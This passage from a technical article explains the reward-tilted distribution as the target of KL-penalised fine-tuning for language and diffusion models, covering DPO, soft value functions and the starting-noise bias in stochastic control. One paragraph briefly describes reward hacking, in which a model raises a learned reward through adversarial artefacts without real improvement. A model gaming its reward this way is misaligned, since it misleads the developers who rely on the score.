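# The reward-tilted distribution as a target for aligning generative models

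## Generative models, rewards and the tilted distribution

The reward-tilted distribution is a target for training generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, video and sound. It is the distribution of an existing model's outputs, with each output made more or less likely according to a score called the reward. In much of the theory of fine-tuning (the further training of a model that already works), this distribution is the intended result.

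### A model as a distribution over outputs

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. A person who asks an image model for "a dog on a beach" a thousand times gets a thousand different pictures, with some kinds appearing often and others hardly ever. We write x for one complete output and p(x) for its probability. For images, p(x) is strictly a density, but this changes little in what follows. Every prompt has its own distribution, but the notation usually leaves the prompt out.

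A language model builds its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The sampler draws one token, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the exact probability of the whole response.

Pretraining adjusts a network to predict the next token across a large body of text, so the resulting model imitates documents and does not, by default, answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

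In reward fine-tuning, the base model is the model when that stage begins. For a chatbot, this is usually a copy that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers, rather than the raw pretrained network. Lambert notes that developers most often measure departures from this copy.

### Diffusion and flow models

Most image generators are instead diffusion or flow models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a finished picture. Time t runs here from 0 (noise) to 1 (the sample). To train such a model, developers blend a real image with random noise, commonly using a share t of the image and 1 − t of the noise. In flow matching, the network learns the blend's velocity, which is the direction the blend moves as t increases, averaged over all the images and noise fields that could have produced it. In a diffusion model, the network learns to predict the noise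 in the blend.

The networks in diffusion and flow models carry the same information, so theorists can treat the two kinds of model together. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) convert both into the score, which is the gradient of the log-density at time t. The score gives the direction in which a half-finished sample would become more typical of samples at that time.

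Generation then means following a differential equation. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) fixes a velocity for every position and time:

dX = v(X, t) dt

Once the starting point is set, so is the entire path, as for a leaf on a steady current. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds a random jolt at every instant:

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB

Here b is the drift, B is Brownian motion (a mathematical model of continuous random movement) and σ(t) sets the size of the random movement at time t. Two runs from the same starting noise now end at different points. A computer approximates the solution of either equation by taking many small steps.

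A sampler with random jolts can produce the same distribution of pictures as one without them. The jolts spread the samples out, but adding σ(t)²/2 times the score to the drift pulls the samples toward regions of higher density and exactly cancels the spreading.

For example, suppose the outputs are single numbers that follow the standard bell curve at every time. The noiseless sampler leaves each number where it began. The noisy sampler adds noise to each number while pulling it back toward zero at a rate of σ²/2 times its value. The bell curve stays the same under both samplers, but a number that starts at 2 stays at 2 under the noiseless sampler and may well finish at −0.7 under the noisy one.

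*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) describes the two samplers as "two different machines that produce the same snapshots", and warns against swapping one for the other when the quantity of interest depends on paths. The snapshots match exactly only when the score is exact. With a learned score and finite steps, both samplers only approximate the intended distribution.

Paths matter in fine-tuning because the amount of noise determines how much of the starting point remains in the finished sample. It also matters when along the path each feature of the sample is determined. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates this with a flow model of handwritten digits, in which the digit is determined first and details such as brightness later.

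Output probabilities are also harder to compute for these models than for language models. Computing the probability density of a finished image requires integrating the divergence of the velocity along the whole noiseless path, and in practice developers have to approximate this integral.

### Where rewards come from

A reward r(x) is a number assigned to an output x. It can come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic checker.

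To build a preference model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a network that gives each response a score, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

probability that a person prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would not change its predictions. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage, according to Lambert.

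An automatic checker can compute a reward without a model of human preferences. Lambert gives two examples. For a sum of primes, a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with 77. For a Fibonacci function, the code must pass a set of unit tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, though some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

Image generators have their own versions of these scores, ranging from ClipScore, a standard measure of how well a picture fits its caption, to networks trained on human ratings. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that score well for reasons no person would endorse, and that training against these networks can fill pictures with artefacts. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

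### Fine-tuning on a reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way of putting a reward to work. The basic loop is short. The current model generates some outputs, the reward model or checker scores them, and an update to the network's parameters makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Methods that do this directly are policy-gradient methods, "policy" being the field's word for the model in training. They rest on one identity. Write q for the model in training and θ for its parameters:

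gradient of the average reward = average over x from q of [ r(x) × gradient of log q(x) ]

The derivation needs only the identity ∇q(x) = q(x) ∇log q(x). This turns a sum over every possible output, which is too large to compute, into an average that we can estimate from samples. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it does not have to be differentiable and can come from a pass-or-fail checker or a neural network. For diffusion models, the same identity applies to the chain of denoising steps instead of the chain of tokens.

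Estimates from a few samples are noisy, so implementations usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Outputs with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected direction of the update if the baseline does not depend on the output whose reward it adjusts.

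If training maximizes only the average reward, the optimal model produces only top-scoring outputs. If a single output scores highest, the model produces it every time. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* gives this as the reason for adding a restraint, without which the distribution diverges or collapses onto a maximum of the reward, and loses the structure of the original data.

### KL divergence and the tilted distribution

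The standard restraint is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions q and p,

KL(q || p) = average over x from q of log( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Developers subtract it from the objective, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(model || base model)

where β, the KL weight, sets the price of departing from the base model. A short argument shows that one distribution does better on this objective than any other, namely

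p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p is the base model's distribution. This is the tilted distribution. Z, the normalising constant, is the base model's average of exp(r(x)/β), and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A small β gives a strong tilt. Papers differ in how they write this: many use λ for 1/β, and others fold β into the reward.

Take a model with only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and a checker that rejects A and accepts the other two.

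| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| β = 1: base × exp(reward) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.544 | 1.859 |
| β = 1: tilted probability | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1 |
| β = 0.5: base × exp(2 × reward) | 0.500 | 2.217 | 1.478 | 4.195 |
| β = 0.5: tilted probability | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 1 |

The sums 1.859 and 4.195 are the values of Z at β = 1 and β = 0.5. The chance of an acceptable output rises from 50% under the base model to 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. The rejected output A becomes rarer but remains possible at every positive β. As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach (0, 0.6, 0.4), which are the base model's probabilities after removing A and renormalizing.

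B and C keep their ratio of 3 to 2 throughout. This holds generally, because Z cancels when one tilted probability is divided by another:

p*(x) / p*(y) = ( p(x) / p(y) ) × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

The tilted distribution therefore keeps the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal reward. Reward alone does not require this, since a model that always produces B and one that produces B and C equally often both score the maximum of 1. The tilted distribution keeps the base model's ratio of B to C, whether or not there was a good reason for that ratio. The formula also implies that adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged, which is useful because Bradley-Terry training does not determine that constant. An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability under the target, however high its reward.

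KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Suppose the model in the example has collapsed during training and now produces only B, while the target is the tilted distribution at β = 1. The reverse KL, KL(model || target), averages over the model's outputs, which are all B, and equals 0.82. The forward KL, KL(target || model), averages over the target's outputs, which include A and C. The model gives A and C zero probability, so the forward KL is infinite.

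Reverse KL therefore penalises a model lightly for missing some of the target's outputs and heavily for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL does the opposite. Lambert uses the usual labels, "mode seeking" for reverse and "mode covering" for forward, where a mode is a separate region of high probability, such as one kind of correct answer. Maximising reward with the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution, whereas training a model to imitate samples from a target minimises the forward KL. Both would be zero if the model matched the target perfectly, but in practice either training stops short or the network cannot represent the target, so the choice between them always matters.

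The tilted distribution also appears outside human feedback. Lu observes that Bayes' rule has the same form. If the reward is the log-probability of an observation given x, and β = 1, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on that observation. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) treats reward fine-tuning as one case of a general "exponential tilting problem". Another case tilts a Gaussian to sample from a distribution specified by an energy function, without a pretrained model.

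The tilted distribution has become close to a default target for diffusion and flow models. *WTF?!* (2026) describes it as "the fundamental object of interest" in existing approaches to reward fine-tuning, then proposes a different target. In 2024, however, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues judged that most methods for fine-tuning diffusion models largely ignored the base model and optimized only the reward. They also proved that adding a KL penalty to the sampling process can fail to produce the tilted distribution, because the starting noise still influences the output.

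The tilted distribution raises two questions. The first is whether the methods people use to train and steer generative models actually reach it. The second is whether reaching it exactly would be desirable, given that the result depends on the reward being right about every output and the base model being right about everything else.

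## Why a KL penalty leads to the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and the proof uses only the definition of KL divergence and the fact that it is never negative.

### The identity

Let q be any distribution over outputs, and write E_q[...] for an average over x drawn from q. By definition,

KL(q || p*) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p*(x) ]

Since p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, its logarithm is log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives

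KL(q || p*) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p(x) ] − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first term on the right is KL(q || p). Multiplying through by β and rearranging,

E_q[r] − β KL(q || p) = β log Z − β KL(q || p*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on q. The last term is zero when q = p* and negative for every other q. So p* is the only optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

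*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same identity under the name "Gibbs variational principle". In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the exponential form of the optimum to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

For example, in the three-output model where A, B and C have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 1, β log Z is 0.620 at β = 1.

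| Model | Average reward | KL from base | Penalised reward | KL(model \|\| p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.824 |
| B and C only, in the ratio 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.620 in every row. At this β, the base model scores higher than both models that never produce a rejected output, because their KL penalty exceeds the extra reward they gain.

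The identity also applies to real networks, which cannot represent every distribution. Because β log Z is the same for every candidate model, the candidate with the highest penalised reward is also the one with the smallest reverse KL to p*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of the procedure as matching a distribution rather than as maximising a reward. The candidate closest to p* in reverse KL can still differ greatly from it in other respects, and when the set of candidates is too small, it may have collapsed onto very few outputs.

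Comparing the exact scores of two models shows which is closer to the tilted distribution. Measuring how close either one is also requires Z, an average over everything the base model can produce.

### When there is no optimum

All of this assumes that Z is finite. Dymetman notes that it always is when the number of possible outputs is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Z is therefore finite for text of capped length and for rewards from pass-or-fail checkers, but it may be infinite when the outputs are continuous and the reward has no upper limit.

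Suppose the base model produces numbers from the standard bell curve, and the reward is x². The base density falls off as exp(−x²/2), while the tilt grows as exp(x²/β). If β is 2 or less, the product does not shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and Z is infinite. The penalised reward then has no maximum. A bell curve centred on zero with variance v scores

v − (β/2)(v − 1 − log v)

which rises without limit as v grows, so training could go on improving the score forever while the outputs spread further and further out. At β = 4 the penalty wins, and the optimum is a bell curve with variance 2.

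### From the base model to the filtered model

As β goes to infinity, exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1 for every output, so the tilted distribution approaches the base model. The best attainable score, β log Z, approaches the base model's average reward. As β goes to zero, the score approaches the highest reward available. In the three-output model, the score is close to 0.5 when β is very large, and it rises to 0.62 at β = 1, 0.72 at β = 0.5 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, approaching 1 as β goes to zero.

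When β is exactly zero, rather than just small, there is no penalty and the optimal model collapses onto the top-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that better rewards or better exploration would not prevent this, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to a model with a single answer. They accept that a user who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but point out that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

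If several outputs tie for the highest reward, as B and C do, every mixture of them has the same average reward, so the mixture that training reaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

Any positive β, however small, breaks the tie. Take a pass-or-fail reward and let a be the share of the base model's outputs that pass. The filtered model is the base model conditioned on passing:

filtered(x) = p(x) / a if x passes, and 0 otherwise

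In the example it is the model that produces B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. Among all models that produce only passing outputs, it is the closest to the base model. For any such model q, every output has p(x) = a × filtered(x), so

KL(q || p) = KL(q || filtered) + log(1/a)

and the right side is smallest when q is the filtered model. The unavoidable cost, log(1/a), is 0.69 when half of the base model's outputs pass and 4.6 when one in a hundred does.

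The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. Taking the filtered model as the target, Dymetman proves that the forward KL is

KL(filtered || p*) = log( 1 + ((1 − a)/a) × exp(−1/β) )

With a = 0.5 this is 0.31 at β = 1, 0.13 at β = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The reverse KL, KL(p* || filtered), is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution gives failing outputs some probability, however small, while the filtered model gives them none. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore infinite on those outputs.

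A standard language model gives every token some probability, so every such model has infinite reverse KL from the filtered model, and reverse KL cannot rank them. Developers who want the filtered model can train towards the tilted distribution with a small β. They can also train on the base model's passing outputs, which minimises the forward KL, a quantity that stays finite.

For graded rewards, as β shrinks to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on getting the top score, provided that some output attains it. This limit keeps variety only among outputs that tie exactly for the top score. A preference model that scores in fine gradations will usually give one response the highest score, leaving only that response in the limit.

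For pass-or-fail rewards the effect of β on the success rate also has a simple form. The log-odds of a probability s are log(s / (1 − s)), and

log-odds of passing under p* = log-odds of passing under the base model + 1/β

A 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman therefore considers the target pass rate a more meaningful setting than β. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If β is 0.5 for every prompt, a base pass rate of 50% rises to 88%, while one of 1% rises only to about 7%.

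### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, meaning the distribution over outputs before any evidence. The evidence is a yes-or-no event O, whose probability given the output x is exp(r(x)/β). Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | O) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

which is the tilted distribution. Z is now the probability that O occurs for a random output of the base model. In their example, O is the event that a text is inoffensive, r(x) is the log-probability of that event, and β = 1.

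Dividing the identity by β turns the training objective into log Z − KL(q || p*). This is the evidence lower bound from statistics, which never exceeds log Z, the log-probability of the evidence, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. Variational inference adjusts q to raise this bound, so KL-penalised fine-tuning is a form of variational inference.

Treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an output passes a check requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Any bounded reward can meet this requirement, since subtracting its maximum from every reward leaves the target unchanged. A pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0 then becomes 0 or −1, so every correct output passes the check and a wrong one passes with probability exp(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5. The tilted distribution is what an observer should believe about an output of the base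 model after learning only that it passed.

This justifies the KL penalty as more than a way to prevent collapse, because the penalty is how the prior enters the calculation. It also separates choosing a target from reaching it. A model may be disappointing because the reward didn't match what people wanted or because the model poorly approximates a good target, and these problems need different fixes.

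The target is a posterior, and training is only one way to sample from it. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) leave the base model unchanged and run several attempts at a task in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and duplicating promising ones along the way. On three agent benchmarks this beat prompting, and with enough computation at sampling time it also beat GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs access to the model's parameters. In AI safety research, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, alongside prompting, as a way to condition a model that predicts text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, they say they are unsure whether predictive modelling is the best description of models trained on human feedback.

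This argument is weakest in assuming that r(x)/β is a log-likelihood. When the reward is the log-probability of a measurement, as in the case Lu describes, the assumption holds by construction at β = 1. It is much harder to defend for a unit test or a preference score. Suppose a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. If correct answers always pass, setting β = 1 implies that the checker also passes e^(-1), or about 37%, of wrong answers, but a real checker's error rate doesn't depend on the developer's choice of β.

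Preference scores come closer, because under the Bradley-Terry model r(x) − r(y) is the log-odds that a person prefers x to y. At β = 1, the tilt therefore multiplies the base model's odds between two outputs by the odds that a person prefers one to the other. Halving β squares that factor, as if a second, independent rater had given the same judgement, and β = 0.1 counts one rater's judgement as ten independent ones. p* is the correct Bayesian update if the evidence is this strong, but Bayes' rule does not establish that anyone has such evidence. Korbak and colleagues say that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

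They also suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise the forward KL to a target work well without being reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable case for thinking in terms of targets, but the identity doesn't show which framework is better, because all models rank in the same order under both descriptions of KL-penalised training.

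### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the formula for p* in the opposite direction. Usually a developer has a reward and wants the optimal model. Solving for the reward instead gives

r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p(x) ) + β log Z

Z is expensive to estimate, which would seem to make this useless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

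probability that a person prefers x to y = σ( β log( p*(x)/p(x) ) − β log( p*(y)/p(y) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In the three-output model at β = 1, the ratio p*/p is 1.462 for B and 0.538 for A. The difference of their logarithms is 1, which is the reward gap between them.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the model in training, q, in the place of p* and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair of a preferred response x and a rejected response y, the loss is

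−log σ( β log( q(x)/p(x) ) − β log( q(y)/p(y) ) )

Each update raises the probability of x and lowers that of y, with more weight on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. The reward is implicit in the model, as β log(q(x)/p(x)), so training needs no separate reward network. It also doesn't require sampling from the model.

DPO produces the tilted distribution if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are enough comparisons, and the network can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when the network is more limited. The base model produces three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, equally often. The model being trained has one adjustable number θ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, respectively. Nearly all the comparisons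 in the data are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1.

DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ, which makes the response with reward 2 more likely than the one with reward 1. This also lowers the probability of the best response, and for a large β the average reward falls below the base model's. This happens even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Maximising the penalised reward over the same models would lower θ instead. DPO therefore lacks the penalised objective's guarantee of reaching the nearest available model in reverse KL.

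### One token at a time

The tilted distribution covers whole responses, but a language model has to choose the next token before the response exists. The link is the soft value function. For a partial response s, define

V(s) = β log( average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's completions x of s )

For a complete response, V is the reward. Before the first token, V is β log Z. Writing s + w for s followed by the token w, the tilted distribution chooses the next token with probability

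p*(w | s) = p(w | s) × exp( (V(s + w) − V(s)) / β )

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate V and leaves p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Sampling token by token therefore gives exactly the tilted distribution over whole responses.

The soft value also satisfies a recursion, the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = β log( sum over w of p(w | s) exp( V(s + w)/β ) )

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a maximum over next steps, while the KL-penalized version takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this soft version as lying between an average and a maximum, with β determining how close it is to each.

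Replacing the soft value with a plain average reward can make the probabilities badly wrong. Suppose that in the three-output model the first token decides between {A, B}, with base probability 0.8, and C, with 0.2. At β = 0.1 the tilted distribution takes the {A, B} branch 60% of the time, because that branch contains a good output and the second token can select it. The average reward on the branch is only 0.375, and using it instead of the soft value cuts the probability of taking the branch to 0.8%. At β = 1 the same substitution gives 68% instead of 71%. Hwang and colleagues accept this kind of bias by training their value network on plain future rewards, and report that it performs well compared with the soft version, which takes more computation.

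*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the factorisation also gives DPO a token-level meaning. For the optimal model, β log(p*(w | s)/p(w | s)) equals V(s + w) − V(s), so the change in a token's log-probability measures how much that token raised or lowered the value of the partial response.

After the intermediate values cancel along a response, the value of the starting state, V = β log Z, remains in the denominator. For a language model, this value is constant for a given prompt because every response starts from the same text. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the value can vary with the initial noise field.

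## The stochastic-control formulation and the starting-noise bias

For diffusion and flow models, theorists usually write KL-penalised fine-tuning as a stochastic control problem, in which a controller steers a noisy process toward a good outcome and is penalised for steering. The standard version has an exact solution, but that solution can differ from the tilted distribution if the finished sample depends on the starting noise.

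In this section r stands for r/β, so the tilted distribution is p(x) exp(r(x)) / Z.

### The controlled process

The base model starts from random noise X_0 and follows dX = b dt + σ dB until it reaches the finished sample X_1. Fine-tuning adds a control u to the drift:

dX = ( b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t) ) dt + σ(t) dB

The noise level σ(t) and the distribution of X_0 stay as they were. Training looks for the control that minimises

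average of [ ∫ ½|u(X_t, t)|² dt − r(X_1) ]

where the integral runs from t = 0 to t = 1. It is called the control cost, and it equals the KL divergence between the trajectories of the controlled process and those of the base model, given the same starting noise. This is a consequence of Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on how the probabilities of random paths change when the drift changes.

A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Over a short time step h, the base model moves a sample from x to a point drawn from a bell curve with mean x + bh and variance σ²h. The control shifts the mean by σuh and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two bell curves with equal variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance:

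(σuh)² / (2σ²h) = ½u²h

Summing this over all steps gives the integral. In the other direction, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derive the control problem as the limit of KL-penalised reinforcement learning when the number of steps goes to infinity.

The noise level σ does not appear in ½u²h, but it still affects how much a given change in drift adds to the KL divergence. Changing the drift by d requires u = d/σ and adds ½d²/σ² per unit of time, so halving the noise quadruples the amount added. Without noise, any change in drift makes the KL divergence infinite, because the base model would never produce the new path.

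The main reason to penalise whole trajectories is convenience. The KL divergence between finished outputs requires their probability densities, which take a lot of computation, whereas the control cost is a sum along a trajectory that the sampler has already produced. *WTF?!* gives this as the reason existing methods turn a noiseless flow into a noisy process, fine-tune that process and then convert it back.

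### The value function and Doob's h-transform

The value function V(x, t) is the lowest average cost still to come for a sample that is at x at time t. Since it counts costs, it has the opposite sign to the soft value of a partial response in a language model. It has an explicit formula in terms of the base model:

h(x, t) = average of exp(r(X_1)) over the base model's trajectories through x at time t

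V(x, t) = −log h(x, t)

The formula follows from the identity that gave the tilted distribution, applied to trajectories that start at x. Average reward minus KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the normalising constant, and for these trajectories that constant is h(x, t).

To attain that maximum, a control has to reproduce the base model's trajectories reweighted by exp(r(X_1)). Doob's h-transform, a much older construction in probability theory, provides one. Consider a single short step again. Reweighting trajectories by their final reward multiplies the probability of each possible next point by the value of h there. Near x, h grows roughly as exp(g · Δ), where Δ is the displacement and g is the gradient of log h. Multiplying a bell curve of variance σ²h by an exponential of this kind gives another bell curve with the same variance and a mean shifted by σ² times the step length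 times g. (In the variance, h is the step length; elsewhere it is the function.) So the reweighted process has the same noise as the base model and the drift b + σ²∇log h, which corresponds to the control

u*(x, t) = σ(t) ∇log h(x, t) = −σ(t) ∇V(x, t)

The optimal control therefore pushes each half-finished sample in the direction in which its prospects improve fastest.

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive the same control from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the differential equation that a value function satisfies. The equation is hard to solve directly because it contains the square of the gradient of V. Substituting h = exp(−V) removes the square and gives a linear equation, which the average that defines h satisfies. In practice, h is still difficult to compute because it is an average over everything the base model might do next.

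### Where the bias comes from

The control changes what happens after X_0, but it does not change how often each X_0 occurs. For a given starting point, the best achievable distribution is

p(X_1 | X_0) exp(r(X_1)) / h(X_0, 0)

and multiplying by the unchanged probability of X_0 gives

optimum(X_0, X_1) = p(X_0, X_1) exp( r(X_1) + V(X_0, 0) )

The tilted distribution has one normalising constant, whereas here each starting point has its own. Averaging over starting points leaves

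optimum(X_1) = p(X_1) exp(r(X_1)) × average of exp(V(X_0, 0)) given X_1

The last factor is the starting-noise bias. If X_0 and X_1 are independent under the base model, then V(X_0, 0) is the same for every X_0, so the factor is constant and the result is the tilted distribution. Otherwise the factor can vary between outputs.

The earlier three-output model, in which only A fails the check, shows the effect. Suppose half of all starting noise is favourable, meaning it usually leads to an acceptable output, and half is unfavourable.

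| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, favourable noise | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Base model, unfavourable noise | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Base model overall | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Optimum with the starting noise fixed | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The pass rate rises from 50% to 66% instead of 73%, so the bias weakens the effect of the reward. The bias also lowers the ratio of B to C from 3:2, which the tilted distribution preserves, to nearly 1:1. This happens because B comes only from favourable noise, where most outputs pass anyway and the normalising constant is therefore large (2.37, against 1.34 for unfavourable noise).

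Language models avoid the problem because all their randomness lies in the choice of tokens, which training can change, and every response to a given prompt shares one normalising constant. The constant differs between prompts, but this is harmless because users choose the prompts and training is not meant to make easy ones more common. The standard control problem treats the starting noise like part of the prompt, so training cannot change its distribution and each starting value has its own normalising constant.

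### A worked Gaussian example

Suppose X_0 and X_1 are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and the reward is r(x) = cx. The tilted distribution is then normal with mean c and variance 1.

For a given X_0, the base model's output has mean ρX_0 and variance 1 − ρ². Tilting a bell curve by exp(cx) shifts its mean by c times its variance, so the controlled output has mean ρX_0 + c(1 − ρ²). Averaging over X_0, whose mean is zero, gives a bell curve with variance 1 and mean

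c(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, the outputs move by 0.36c, about a third of the way. They do not move when ρ = 1, as in a noiseless sampler for this model.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that this extreme is the normal situation in flow matching, where the usual sampler is a noiseless ODE. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that the standard control problem then leaves the model unchanged. The control is multiplied by σ, which is zero, so it has no effect however informative the reward is.

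Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, add a control directly to the noiseless flow, so that dX = (b + u) dt, and penalise the size of u. This moves the samples, but the penalty is no longer a KL divergence, and the optimum differs from the tilted distribution. They solve the case of a Gaussian model whose reward falls with the squared distance from a point a. According to their formulas, a tilt that moves the mean halfway to a also halves the variance, while the noiseless control that moves the mean equally far cuts the variance to a quarter. They present this as an alternative objective rather than an approximation to the tilted distribution.

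### Path KL and output KL

Another way to see the bias is to compare the two divergences. The path KL compares whole trajectories, including the starting noise, and the output KL compares only the finished samples. They are related by the chain rule for KL divergence:

path KL = output KL + average KL between the routes taken to each output

Here a route is everything that precedes the finished sample. The last term is never negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the output KL. The two are equal only if the fine-tuned model reaches each output by the same routes, in the same proportions, as the base model.

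For a language model the two are always equal, because the tokens in a response include every step the sampler took to produce it, whereas an image does not include the noise it started from.

Average reward minus output KL is at most log Z. Path KL is at least as large as output KL, so average reward minus path KL is also at most log Z. It equals log Z only if the model produces the tilted distribution and keeps the base model's distribution over paths to each output. If high-reward images tend to come from certain noise fields, such a model must start from those fields more often, which the standard control problem does not allow.

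In the Gaussian example with c = 1, the tilted distribution has an output KL of 0.5 from the base model and an average reward of 1, so it scores 0.5 if the penalty applies only to outputs. With ρ = 0.8 and the starting noise fixed, producing the same outputs requires a path KL of at least 1.39, which lowers the score to −0.39, below the unchanged base model's score of 0. The best control shifts the outputs by 0.36 and scores 0.18. An optimiser that solves this problem perfectly will therefore move away from the tilted distribution, even if training starts there.

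### Letting the starting noise change

One remedy is to optimise the distribution of the starting noise together with the control. Uehara and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, gives a rigorous treatment. The path KL now has two parts, the control cost and the KL divergence between the new starting distribution and the original noise. Tang shows that the problem separates. The optimal control for each starting point is the same as before, and the best starting distribution is

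new start(X_0) ∝ noise(X_0) × exp(−V(X_0, 0))

This is also a tilted distribution, with −V as the reward. Multiplying it by the optimal distribution of trajectories from each starting point cancels the factor exp(V(X_0, 0)), so the final samples follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly.

In the Gaussian example, the new starting noise has mean ρc. This shifts the outputs by ρ²c, and the control adds c(1 − ρ²), for a total of c. The penalty splits in the same proportions, with ρ²c²/2 for the starting noise and (1 − ρ²)c²/2 for the control, which sum to the output KL. In the three-output example, favourable noise would have to make up 64% of starts instead of half.

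The drawback is that the new starting distribution can be hard to sample from. Ordinary random noise is trivial to generate, but noise tilted by exp(−V) can have a complicated shape, particularly if the sampler is nearly noiseless and the starting point largely determines the output. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this merely moves the difficulty, since representing the starting noise requires a second model.

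*A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) trains only the starting noise. The gains shrank as the number of sampling steps grew. The method restricts the starting noise to a Gaussian, which in general cannot match the distribution that Tang derives.

### The memoryless schedule

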